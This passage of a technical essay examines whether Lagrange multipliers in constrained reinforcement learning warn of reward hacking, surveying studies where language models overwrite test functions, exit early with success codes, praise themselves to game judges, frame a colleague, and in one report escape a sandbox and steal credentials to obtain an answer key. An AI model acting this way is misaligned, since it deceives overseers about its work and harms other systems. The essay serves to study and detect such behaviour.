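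Standard software appears to do the opposite of what the theorem requires. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) looked up the default settings in three reference programs for safe reinforcement learning. The multiplier's step size was 117 times the policy's in two of them and 167 times in the third. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds, but they are far from zero. Engineers have a practical reason to use such settings, because a slow multiplier lets the system break the limit for a long time. However, the settings reduce stability. In *CSPO* (2026), a standard PPO-based method showed larger cost oscillations and greater sensitivity to tuning when the multiplier's step size varied.

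Some oscillation in the multiplier reflects real changes in the price. In Baelde's example, a program bids for online advertising space and has to spend a fixed budget each day. The multiplier is the shadow price of the budget, and it should rise and fall with the daily traffic. But training can also add oscillation. The policy learns from an estimate of cost that lags behind changes in the environment, while the multiplier responds to the measured cost. In a simplified model of training near the solution, a regular mismatch between the estimated and measured costs can make the swings grow. Baelde found such an oscillation in a trained agent and suppressed it by basing both updates on the same cost estimate. However, any bias in that estimate then shifts the limit that training enforces, so the multiplier would settle at the price of a slightly different limit.

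### Recovering the price from an oscillating log

The simplest remedy is to average the multiplier over late training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can work. Under standard assumptions, the average of the policies and the average of the multipliers approach the solution, even if the individual policies and multipliers circle it forever. Averaging is a poor way to get a usable policy, because averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't average their behavior, but the multiplier is a single number and can be averaged directly.

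The readings for the robot that switches immediately are 21, 20.5, 20 and 19.5 in one cycle, and they average 20.25. The average is 25 for the robot that reacts ten updates late. The multiplier rises three times as fast as it falls, so during the delay it overshoots further above 20 than below it. This bias remains after averaging removes the oscillation.

Training again with a smaller step size would reveal the bias. Halving the step size from 10 to 5 lowers the slow-reacting robot's average from 25 to 22.5. Extending the line through these two points to a step size of zero gives 20, so halving the step size halved the error. Real training is unlikely to follow an exactly straight line, but if the average changes with the step size, it does not yet equal the shadow price.

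Repeating the training with different random seeds helps with noise. Spoor and colleagues had enough noise in their sweeps that they smoothed their results. Repetition can't correct the bias, because every run has the same step size and delay. Averaging over seeds can also hide the oscillation. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit, the average over seeds looked stable, but in a single run the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

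Their own solution makes the final values converge, so no averaging is needed. At each step, it replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the circling path inward. They show that in general both the policy and the multiplier need this change. Their proof covers the idealized problem in terms of occupation measures, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

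A penalty sweep is the strongest check on the multiplier's dynamics because it doesn't use a changing multiplier. If the sweep gives a slope of 20 at the limit and the averaged log gives 25, the controller probably caused the difference. But a sweep takes extra training runs, and avoiding those is the main appeal of the logged multiplier. A company with many similar tasks could sweep a few of them and rely on the logs for the rest, provided it kept the same training settings.

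### What the units do to the number

Other errors remain even if the multiplier converges perfectly. The price still depends on the units of both reward and cost. If the fast route causes ten near-misses for every collision, and the designer counts near-misses instead of collisions and raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.5 to match, the price is 2 units of reward per near-miss.

Stooke and colleagues wanted their controller to behave the same way at any reward scale, so they multiplied the cost gradient by β = ‖∇J‖/‖∇C‖. Training then went almost identically with rewards ten times larger or smaller. Spoor and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling in their sweeps.

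This makes the controller easier to tune, but it can remove the warning from the log. When training settles at a binding limit, the reward gradient balances the penalty gradient, so ∇J = λ\*∇C. The ratio β then equals the shadow price λ\*, and the logged multiplier approaches 1 in every task, however severe the conflict. An engineer who uses this method would therefore have to record β as well.

One way to take the units out without losing the price is to report an *elasticity*:

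λ\*d/J\*(d).

This is the percentage by which the attainable reward grows when the limit grows by 1%. For the robot it is 20 × 0.05/7, or about 0.14. Doubling the reward (40 × 0.05/14) or counting near-misses (2 × 0.5/7) leaves it unchanged.

Elasticity corrects only for scale. Suppose the slow route also causes 0.2 near-misses per trip but no collisions. With a limit of 0.5 near-misses, the elasticity is 0.17 instead of 0.14. Near-misses and collisions are no longer proportional, so the designer has changed the problem as well as the units.

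Elasticity also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 for every completed trip, the robot behaves as before and the shadow price is still 20, but the elasticity falls to 20 × 0.05/17, or about 0.06. If the average reward is zero, the elasticity is undefined, and if the average reward is negative, so is the elasticity.

The measure is also sensitive to the designer's strictness, which didn't affect the robot's price:

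| Cost limit | Price | Reward per trip | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.19 | 20 | 9.8 | 0.39 |

A stricter limit makes the conflict look milder, and a limit of zero makes the elasticity zero for any finite price. Elasticity is therefore a poor basis for ranking tasks with different limits or baseline rewards, though it is useful for checking whether a change in the price is just a change of scale.

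### When several limits bind together

A robot with two limits can have more than one correct set of prices. Suppose a fast trip uses 120 watt-hours of battery and a slow trip uses 100, and the designer limits the average to 105. The battery limit then allows the fast route on a quarter of trips, exactly as the collision limit does. Write λ_c for the collision multiplier and λ_b for the battery multiplier. The two routes are worth the same whenever

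0.2λ_c + 20λ_b = 4,

so λ_c = 20 with λ_b = 0 is a solution, and so is λ_c = 0 with λ_b = 0.2, along with everything in between.

The units determine which pair appears in the log. Suppose both multipliers start at zero and dual ascent uses the same small step size for each. If the designer measures battery use in kilowatt-hours, the collision multiplier settles near 19.8. If the designer uses watt-hours, the battery violations are numerically a thousand times larger, the battery multiplier supplies nearly all of the penalty, and the collision multiplier settles near 0.002. Anyone looking only at the collision multiplier would see a serious conflict in one log and none in the other. A better controller, a longer average or more seeds would not remove this discrepancy, because both results are correct solutions.

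Operations researchers call such a solution *degenerate* and have dealt with this problem for decades. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) described the problems that can arise with the sensitivity reports of standard software, and tested better methods on a large model of an oil refinery. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (Koltai and Terlaky, 2000) warned that managers who misunderstand shadow prices could make decisions that cause considerable financial losses. *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011) found that most software still gave misleading information in degenerate cases.

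Part of the solution is to report two shadow prices for each limit, one for loosening it and one for tightening it. Dimény and Koltai (2020) compute both in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*. For the robot, the price of loosening the collision limit alone is 0, because the battery limit still restricts the fast route. The price of tightening it is 20, because doing so reduces the reward by 20 units per collision.

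Neither price shows the effect of loosening both limits together. Raising them to 0.06 collisions and 106 watt-hours lets the robot take the fast route on 30% of trips and earn 7.2, a gain of 0.2. So an engineer has to test limits together as well as separately, as with the simulated car of Moghimi and Ávila Pires. With many limits, there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

A price also holds only over a range of the limit. *Determining All Nondegenerate Shadow Prices for the Transportation Problem* points out that in a degenerate solution, this range can have zero width for the prices of warehouse capacity. Dimény and Koltai give three small linear programs in which the same limit is set at 14.5 and has a price of 1.04. In all three, the price holds until the limit reaches 15. Above 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one program and to 0.43 in another, and the third program has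 no solution. A manager who saw only the price and its range could not tell these cases apart.

Dimény and Koltai recommend calculating the best result over the whole range of possible limits, which is the return-cost frontier. Their software does this by solving a series of linear programs. For a robot with a neural network policy, each point on the frontier requires at least one more training run, whereas for a language model one batch of scored answers can be used for every limit.

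## The objection that a price covers only the harms someone wrote down

Even after tracing the whole return-cost frontier, an engineer knows the price only of the harms in the specification. A multiplier exists because a designer wrote down a cost and a limit, and conduct that adds nothing to that cost can't raise the multiplier. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object to constrained training on these grounds in *Correlated Proxies*, arguing that it replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of designing constraints. Reward hacking makes the problem worse because it often relies on conduct that nobody thought to forbid.

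Suppose the delivery robot discovers a shortcut through the marble lobby of an office building. The shortcut earns 12 and causes no collisions, but the robot's wheels scratch the floor on every trip, and nobody counts scratches. Before the discovery, the collision limit of 0.05 had a price of 20. Now the best policy is to take the shortcut every time, so the collision limit is slack and its price is zero. Dual ascent with a step size of 12 lowers the multiplier by 0.6 per round, so it reaches zero in about 34 rounds. To an engineer reading the log, the conflict would seem to be fading, even though the robot is still damaging the floor.

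If the designer had counted scratches and allowed one every ten trips, the robot would take the lobby on 10% of trips and the fast route on 25%, and earn 7.6. The price of a scratch would then be 6, and the price of a collision would return to 20. Leaving out the limit on scratches therefore also changed the price of collisions. Similarly, the robot that scans one parcel all day has a collision price of zero because it never leaves the depot and so never hits anyone.

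### Why omissions get worse with optimization

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when pursuing an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so the state s must satisfy G(s) ≤ 0, where G rises with every attribute. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as the resources allow.

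If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, and raise its score.

The lowest value might still be tolerable, so the main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person's true utility eventually falls to u or lower, however low u is. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete objective forever while repeatedly returning to acceptable states.

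In their example, the designer of a system that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses illustrative starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero. Its last row adds a safety limit to the example.

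| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best for the system's objective | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with well-being of at least 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | 5 | 17.2 |

Optimization can help as the system moves from the first row toward the second, then do harm as it moves on to the third. The limit in the last row has a shadow price of about 0.82, so the system would gain about 0.82 units of revenue and engagement if the designer accepted one unit less of well-being. The price reflects a real conflict with well-being, but diversity, which has no price, still falls to zero.

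Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that its objective omits, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to let the person revise the objective regularly, using the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it:

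(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂G/∂sᵢ).

At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so it makes sense to reward revenue. At the designer's best state, all four sensitivities are 0.1, which is also the shadow price of the shared resource. Beyond that state, diversity is worth more than revenue at the margin, so the designer should change the objective. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to raise utility, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and the designer revises the objective before the world has changed much. Combining the two remedies reaches the best state if the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holds the others fixed.

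Sensitivities would therefore provide the warning that the multiplier can't, but the person has to compute them from true utility, including the attributes missing from the specification.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reached a similarly pessimistic result without assuming shared resources. They call a pair of rewards, one written and one true, *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

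J_written(π) < J_written(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, the written reward could favor a change that makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. Suppose the written reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot makes a fixed choice for each room, the written and true rewards form an unhackable pair, because any increase in the written reward adds at least one cleaned room, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most one. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more written reward than cleaning the other two rooms but has less true value.

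The first pair also becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic has a written reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic on 90% of days and the kitchen every day has a written reward of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the robot may use any randomized policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Both returns are linear in the occupation measure, so unless the two rewards agree up to scale, some small change in how the robot spends its time raises one return and lowers the other.

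Randomization also closed the duality gap in Paternain and colleagues' theorem, so the assumption that makes the shadow price exact also makes nearly every imperfect reward hackable. Adding a cost doesn't avoid this, because a robot trained with a fixed multiplier maximizes r − λc, which is another written reward.

This definition is strict because one bad pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition, which starts from a trusted *base policy* and requires the written reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. When they trained self-driving cars to maximize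 it, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

### Loopholes in the training of language models

Researchers have documented many such exploits in language models. None of the experiments below kept a multiplier for the exploit, so the statements about what a multiplier would have done are inferences from the rewards.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The instructions mentioned a function for testing the solution but never showed it, so a model could overwrite it with its own. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 if the code passed either the true tests or the model's own. Deng and colleagues call hacking dominant once half of the sampled answers show it. The time hacking took to become dominant varied widely between runs,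 and some models that rarely cheated at first discovered the exploit and quickly came to rely on it.

The reward contained no cost, so no multiplier could have moved. Suppose the designers had limited the share of answers that tamper with the tests. If a model solves each problem honestly in only 5% of attempts, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.15 for passing, while a tampered one earns 3. The limit would have a shadow price of 2.85 per tampered answer, which is a clear warning. But a multiplier that starts at zero stays there until tampering exceeds the limit, so counting tampered answers would have revealed the problem sooner.

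To price the exploit, the designers would also have needed a way to count it. Deng and colleagues flagged a model's test function if it accepted a placeholder answer, rejected a correct solution, or was weaker than the true tests. A designer who can run those checks has the true tests, and so already knows enough to remove the exploit by rewarding solutions that pass them.

When people's ratings serve as the reward, a model can learn to flatter them instead of helping them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups this *sycophancy* with other surface features that win approval without improving the answer. It is hard to tell how often user ratings produce sycophancy, because nobody observes the true quality of the answers.

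In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a related flaw into the reward so they could measure it. A language model judge scored each answer for quality, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a blessing for the user. Hacking appeared in six of eight experiments, beginning between step 68 and step 478. The total reward then kept rising while the quality score stalled or fell.

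On a test of health advice, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. The model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored only 36.1. The model trained with the bonus for blessings scored 43.2, losing most of the gain from training but still scoring slightly above the original. If the test is a proxy for true reward, only the self-praising model meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking.

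Self-praise had no penalty here either. A limit on it would have had a shadow price of roughly 0.5 per answer, minus any loss in quality, from the first step to the last. But the multiplier would have stayed at zero until self-praise exceeded the limit, which might have taken hundreds of steps in the slowest experiments. A multiplier for harmful answers, like the one in Safe RLHF, would probably not have responded at all, because a boastful answer isn't harmful in that sense.

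In late 2025, Anthropic reported that language models that learned to hack rewards in its training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models could pass programming tests by cheating in three ways, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and using the right format earned 1.

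When the instructions described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents in earlier training, two of the four learned to cheat. The effect on other behavior was inconsistent. The four runs of those two models scored between 5.7% and 12.8% on a combined score from several misalignment tests. Most of the rise over models trained without the exploits came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases.

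A limit on cheating would have had a shadow price, as in the test-overwriting case, but a limit on framing a colleague would have had a shadow price of zero. The training tasks were programming problems with no colleague to frame, so the model could not have violated that limit. A shadow price covers only conduct that can occur in the training environment.

Later work at Anthropic found worse effects in a larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 real training environments with known exploits. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned.

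### Can designers write the limits fast enough?

Designers could add a limit for each exploit they discover, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it is hard to keep up. Deng and colleagues cite the company as reporting that loopholes had begun to outpace fixes. The original statement broadly supports them, though it covers faulty environments as well as exploits. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 reward hacks and misconfigurations had "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". It also described a review process in which a person had to rule on every flagged environment.

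Anthropic then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It concedes that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that some flawed environments went undetected. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. But Anthropic repeated in a September follow-up that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

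Writing a cost function for each exploit would not have avoided the backlog, because people can't limit an exploit until they have identified it. Elsewhere, Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark measures them.

Writing down the right concern may not be enough either. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's models gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. If a cost detector is flawed, the measured cost can likewise fall while the conduct continues, so a falling multiplier doesn't prove that the problem is fixed.

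### Pricing every departure from a trusted policy

The main reply to the objection is to limit how far the system may depart from a policy that people already trust, instead of naming harms. The multiplier on that limit is a shadow price on any departure, including ones that nobody imagined. Language model training already uses a version of this idea, the penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref). If the designer fixed the allowed KL divergence instead of β, the optimal β would be the shadow price of departing from π_ref.

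Suppose the trusted delivery robot takes its usual route, which earns 6, on 99% of trips, and the lobby, which earns 12, on 1%. A limit of 0.6 on the divergence lets a new policy raise the lobby's share to about 25%. The price is then about 1.7 units of reward per unit of divergence. An engineer would learn that the reward favors something the trusted robot seldom does, even though nobody specified anything about floors.

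In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models, each of which scored one aspect of a text's quality. Beyond a certain score, such a model stops being a useful guide. Their method keeps the language model close to its starting point while bringing each score to its target, and it uses multipliers to weight the scores. They report that this kept each reward model within its useful range and improved the results.

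This method reverses the roles, making closeness to the language model's familiar behavior the objective and the scores the constraints. Each multiplier measures how much further the model has to move from that behavior to gain another point on the corresponding score. A high multiplier could therefore be a useful warning that a score is pulling the model strongly away from familiar behavior. However, the method confines the multipliers to values between −1 and 1, so a log can't show how far a price would have risen above 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the function used to confine the multipliers also made them slow to fall after the model had met a constraint, and replaces it with a simple cutoff. The paper set the target by training a model on the reward alone and comparing the results with a more trusted evaluator,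 so the approach still needs some measure of true quality.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit distance. Let κ be the correlation between written and true reward under the base policy. Let D be the square root of the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupation measures, which grows quickly when the new policy does things the base policy rarely did. If each gain is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

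true gain ≥ (written gain − D√(1 − κ²)) / κ.

With a correlation of 0.8, the square root √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6. If the written reward rises by one standard deviation at a distance of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain takes a distance of 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may not improve.

They compared several such penalties in simulations where the written reward left out or undervalued something important. In the pandemic task, the written reward ignored the political harm some restrictions cause, and in the glucose task it put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

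| Task | Base policy | Trained on written reward alone | With KL penalty on actions | With χ² penalty on occupation measure | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the written reward alone was disastrous in all three tasks, while the χ² penalty made every policy better than the base policy. These are strong results for a method that needs no list of harms. But Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each method's best penalty weight, which they needed the true reward to pick. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty limited good changes as well as bad ones, and the policy improved only about a tenth as much as it did when trained on the true reward.

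The choice of distance also matters. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Under a price on differences between actions, a dangerous policy would therefore count as a small departure. A price per unit of KL divergence is also hard to compare between training methods, because *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* shows that reinforcement learning produces much more divergence than picking the best of several answers, for the same amount of optimization.

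Short exploits can also have a small KL penalty. Suppose a model originally ends the program early in one answer out of 10,000. A new model that always does so has a divergence from the original of log 10,000, or about 9.2. With β = 0.02, one of the values that Golechha and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.18, while passing the tests earns 4 points. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with their finding that most models learned to cheat despite the penalty. In two pairs of runs, a higher penalty also made the models more likely to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. Golechha and colleagues consider that result preliminary.

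Even with a good measure of distance, the price doesn't show whether a departure is good or bad. If the rare route were a harmless new cycle path instead of a marble lobby, but still earned 12 and the trusted robot still took it on 1% of trips, the price of departure would again be 1.7. An engineer who treated that price as an alarm would stop the robot from finding better routes.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, a high price can even be good news. When the price is for a limit on D, the frontier is concave, so the gain in written reward is at least the price times D. If the price, measured in standard deviations of written reward, is above √(1 − κ²), the true reward must have risen. With a correlation of 0.8, this threshold is 0.6, so a price of 0.7 guarantees an improvement and a price of 0.2 does not. A high price means the system gained a lot of written reward without going far from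 familiar behavior, which leaves less room for unseen harm.

That reading depends on knowing the correlation, which would differ between the lobby and the cycle path. To estimate it, people would have to judge a sample of the trusted robot's trips. A random sample of 50 trips has a 61% chance of including none through the lobby. In that case the judges would find nothing wrong, just as people checking a small batch of answers can miss a language model's rare exploit.

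## The view that behavior gives better warning

An engineer needs a program that detects test tampering to assign it a shadow price. With that program, the engineer can check more simply whether the task rewards tampering, by counting the tampered answers and seeing whether the count rises during training. The count doesn't depend on a duality theorem or on where the designer set the limit, and it changes sooner than a logged multiplier.

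Counting violations also creates no training pressure to evade the detector. Deng and colleagues warn that when a detector's output enters the reward, training can teach the model to hide its hacking. Dual ascent carries this risk once the limit binds, because the multiplier then lowers the reward for every detected violation.

By the time a plain count shows that cheating is common, the model has already learned to cheat. Most research on behavioral signals therefore aims for an earlier warning.

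### Predicting when cheating takes over

Deng and colleagues try to predict hacking before a training run starts. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step when at least half the sampled answers are hacks. Onset depends on the training *recipe*, which consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate, and the number of answers sampled per problem. Onset also varies between runs of the same recipe, so they predict a distribution of onset times.

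Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the model's answer to each problem is correct, a hack, or neither, without modeling the neural network. At each step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities, then raises the probability of the kinds of answer that earned more reward than others to the same problem. These changes also affect problems outside the batch, because a trick that works on one problem often works on another. They estimate the strength of these effects from real training runs.

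They recorded 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, using about 9,000 GPU hours. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for each of eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they also predicted each onset from five real runs of the same recipe.

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
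| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early onset that 80% of runs exceed | 7.9% | 8.3% |

Onset varies so much that five real runs of the target recipe give a noisy median. A simulator fitted to a smaller model can beat them because it can repeat each recipe 100 times. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a company that wants to stop before hacking takes over.

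Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among problem orders they had designed by hand to delay hacking. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders than with four baseline orders, and before onset the models gave slightly more correct, honest answers. Some of this gain may come from the hand design, since Deng and colleagues report no real runs of the orders the simulator rejected. One baseline, the common practice of starting with easy problems, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

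The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, and each run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator therefore uses less processor time than real runs when a company compares three or more recipes, not counting the time spent sampling the starting model's answers.

### What the starting model leaves open

The initial hacking rate did not determine onset, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Sampling more answers per problem tended to bring onset forward. Training can reinforce a hack only after sampling it, and a larger batch is more likely to include one. If 1% of the answers to a problem are hacks, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance.

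These findings mean that a price computed from the starting model can't be used to predict when hacking will take over. The formula leaves out the learning rate, the order of the problems, and the number of answers per problem, so two recipes that differ only in these settings have the same price, even if one reaches onset much later.

The formula can also miss hacking altogether because it doesn't account for how tricks spread between problems. Suppose that on every problem, 5% of the starting model's answers are correct, 1% are hacks, and the rest fail. A correct answer and a hack each earn 3 points more than a failure. With a penalty β of 0.001 for moving away from the starting model, the default in these experiments, the ideal policy gives no failing answers and keeps the original ratio of five correct answers to one hack, so about 17% of its answers are hacks. Yet the shadow price of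 a 10% limit on hacks is only 0.0006.

The earlier estimate of 2.85 for a similar limit assumed that the model's honest success rate would stay at 5%. The formula assumes that the model can learn correct answers as easily as hacks. But a network can overwrite the test function in the same way on every problem, while an honest solution usually needs a new algorithm each time. This advantage helps hacks spread, and the simulator can learn it from the reference runs. So a closed-form price near zero gives little reassurance when one trick works on many problems.

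The starting model may still show which way a behavior will change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features of a language model as it trained on school mathematics. It used the Price equation from evolutionary biology (unrelated to shadow prices), which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. A feature's initial correlation with the reward was associated with the direction in which training changed that feature, but the size and path of the change could differ.

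A similar rule applies to the ideal policy. Under weak optimization, its expected cost changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and cost in the starting model's answers. In the two-answer example, where the unsafe answer earns 2 extra points, the covariance is 0.5 if half the answers are unsafe, but only 0.02 if 1% are. Both values are positive, so optimization increases unsafe answers in either case. Noise could easily hide the smaller covariance, even though optimizing at β = 0.25 would raise unsafe answers from 1% to 97%.

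### Looking for exploits too rare to sample

A count and a shadow price both miss any exploit that never appears in the sample. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to find such exploits by *importance sampling*, which draws from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference.

The group trained a copy of a model to write exploits, then had the copy write out its reasoning. It gave the first few words of this reasoning to the original model, which completed the answer. To estimate how often the original model would cheat unprompted, EleutherAI weighted each successful exploit by the ratio

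p(opening)/q(opening),

where p is the opening's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the source of the openings. If the source produces an opening once in 10 attempts and the original model would produce it once in 10,000, the exploit gets a weight of 0.001.

The estimates were much too low early in training. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the estimate was 3 exploits per billion answers, while direct sampling found about 3 per 10,000. The borrowed openings usually steered the model toward a deliberate exploit, but most early exploits seemed accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%, and the estimate of 1.2% was much closer to the measured rate of 6.6%.

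The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first two or three checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of answers. The chance that an exploit that emerged had a steeper slope than one that did not was 90% with two checkpoints and 100% with three. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which the exploit did not emerge came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI suspects that the task was too easy. It also trained the models on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the method has not been tested on a model that discovers exploits on its own.

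These underestimates would distort a price less than a count, because the price formula uses the logarithm of the exploit's rate. Suppose the unsafe answer in the two-answer example appears 1 time in 1,000. At β = 0.05, the true price is 1.76, and underestimating the rate by a factor of 100,000 lowers the estimate only to 1.19. At β = 0.25, the same error would lower the estimate from 0.82 to zero. Importance sampling might therefore improve a price computed for strong optimization, though no published study appears to have tried this.

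### Testing where the reward comes from

Other researchers test whether a high score depends on the right features of the answer. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, change an answer's format without changing its meaning, then change its content without changing its format. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and K is the drop from changing the content, the test computes roughly

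F/(F + K)

and raises an alarm if the result is above about 0.6. In one of their examples, changing the format of a good summary lowered its score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15. The ratio is 0.35, so there is no alarm. For simulated robots and games, they change details such as the physics settings. If a small change in friction wipes out a robot's high score, the robot was probably exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

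They tested their detector on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments. Of its alarms, 78.4% were correct, and it caught 81.7% of the hacking. In language model training, they report that 74.2% of alarms were correct and that the detector caught 78.6% of the hacking. Those figures match the results for the best single combination of task and judge, and in another comparison the full detector scored 71.7% and 75.2%. In language model runs with ten checkpoints, the alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. Monitoring increased computation by 2.1% to 4.2%.

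The stress test works only if the engineer guesses which features a model might exploit. When Akter and colleagues tried it on confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, it caught only 11% to 18% of them, because changing the format leaves a false claim in place. Another part of their detector, which tracks how well the judge's scores agree with people's, caught 67% to 71%.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, test for cheating without naming features. Their method, TRACE, assumes that a model cheats when cheating takes less work than solving the task. It cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures the expected reward at each cutoff. A model that has found a leaked answer can earn the full reward almost at once, while the reward for a model that needs most of its reasoning to solve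 the problem stays low until late. The area under the curve of reward against reasoning length therefore tends to be larger for a cheating model.

TRACE outperformed the strongest monitor that reads the model's reasoning by more than 65% in mathematics, and a smaller monitor by more than 30% in programming. It also found unknown loopholes during training, which a multiplier for a named harm can't do. A high TRACE score is a reason to read the answers but not proof of cheating, because a model may also need little reasoning for an easy problem. Some exploits may take as much reasoning as an honest solution, so TRACE could miss them.

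### What a model can recognize before it cheats

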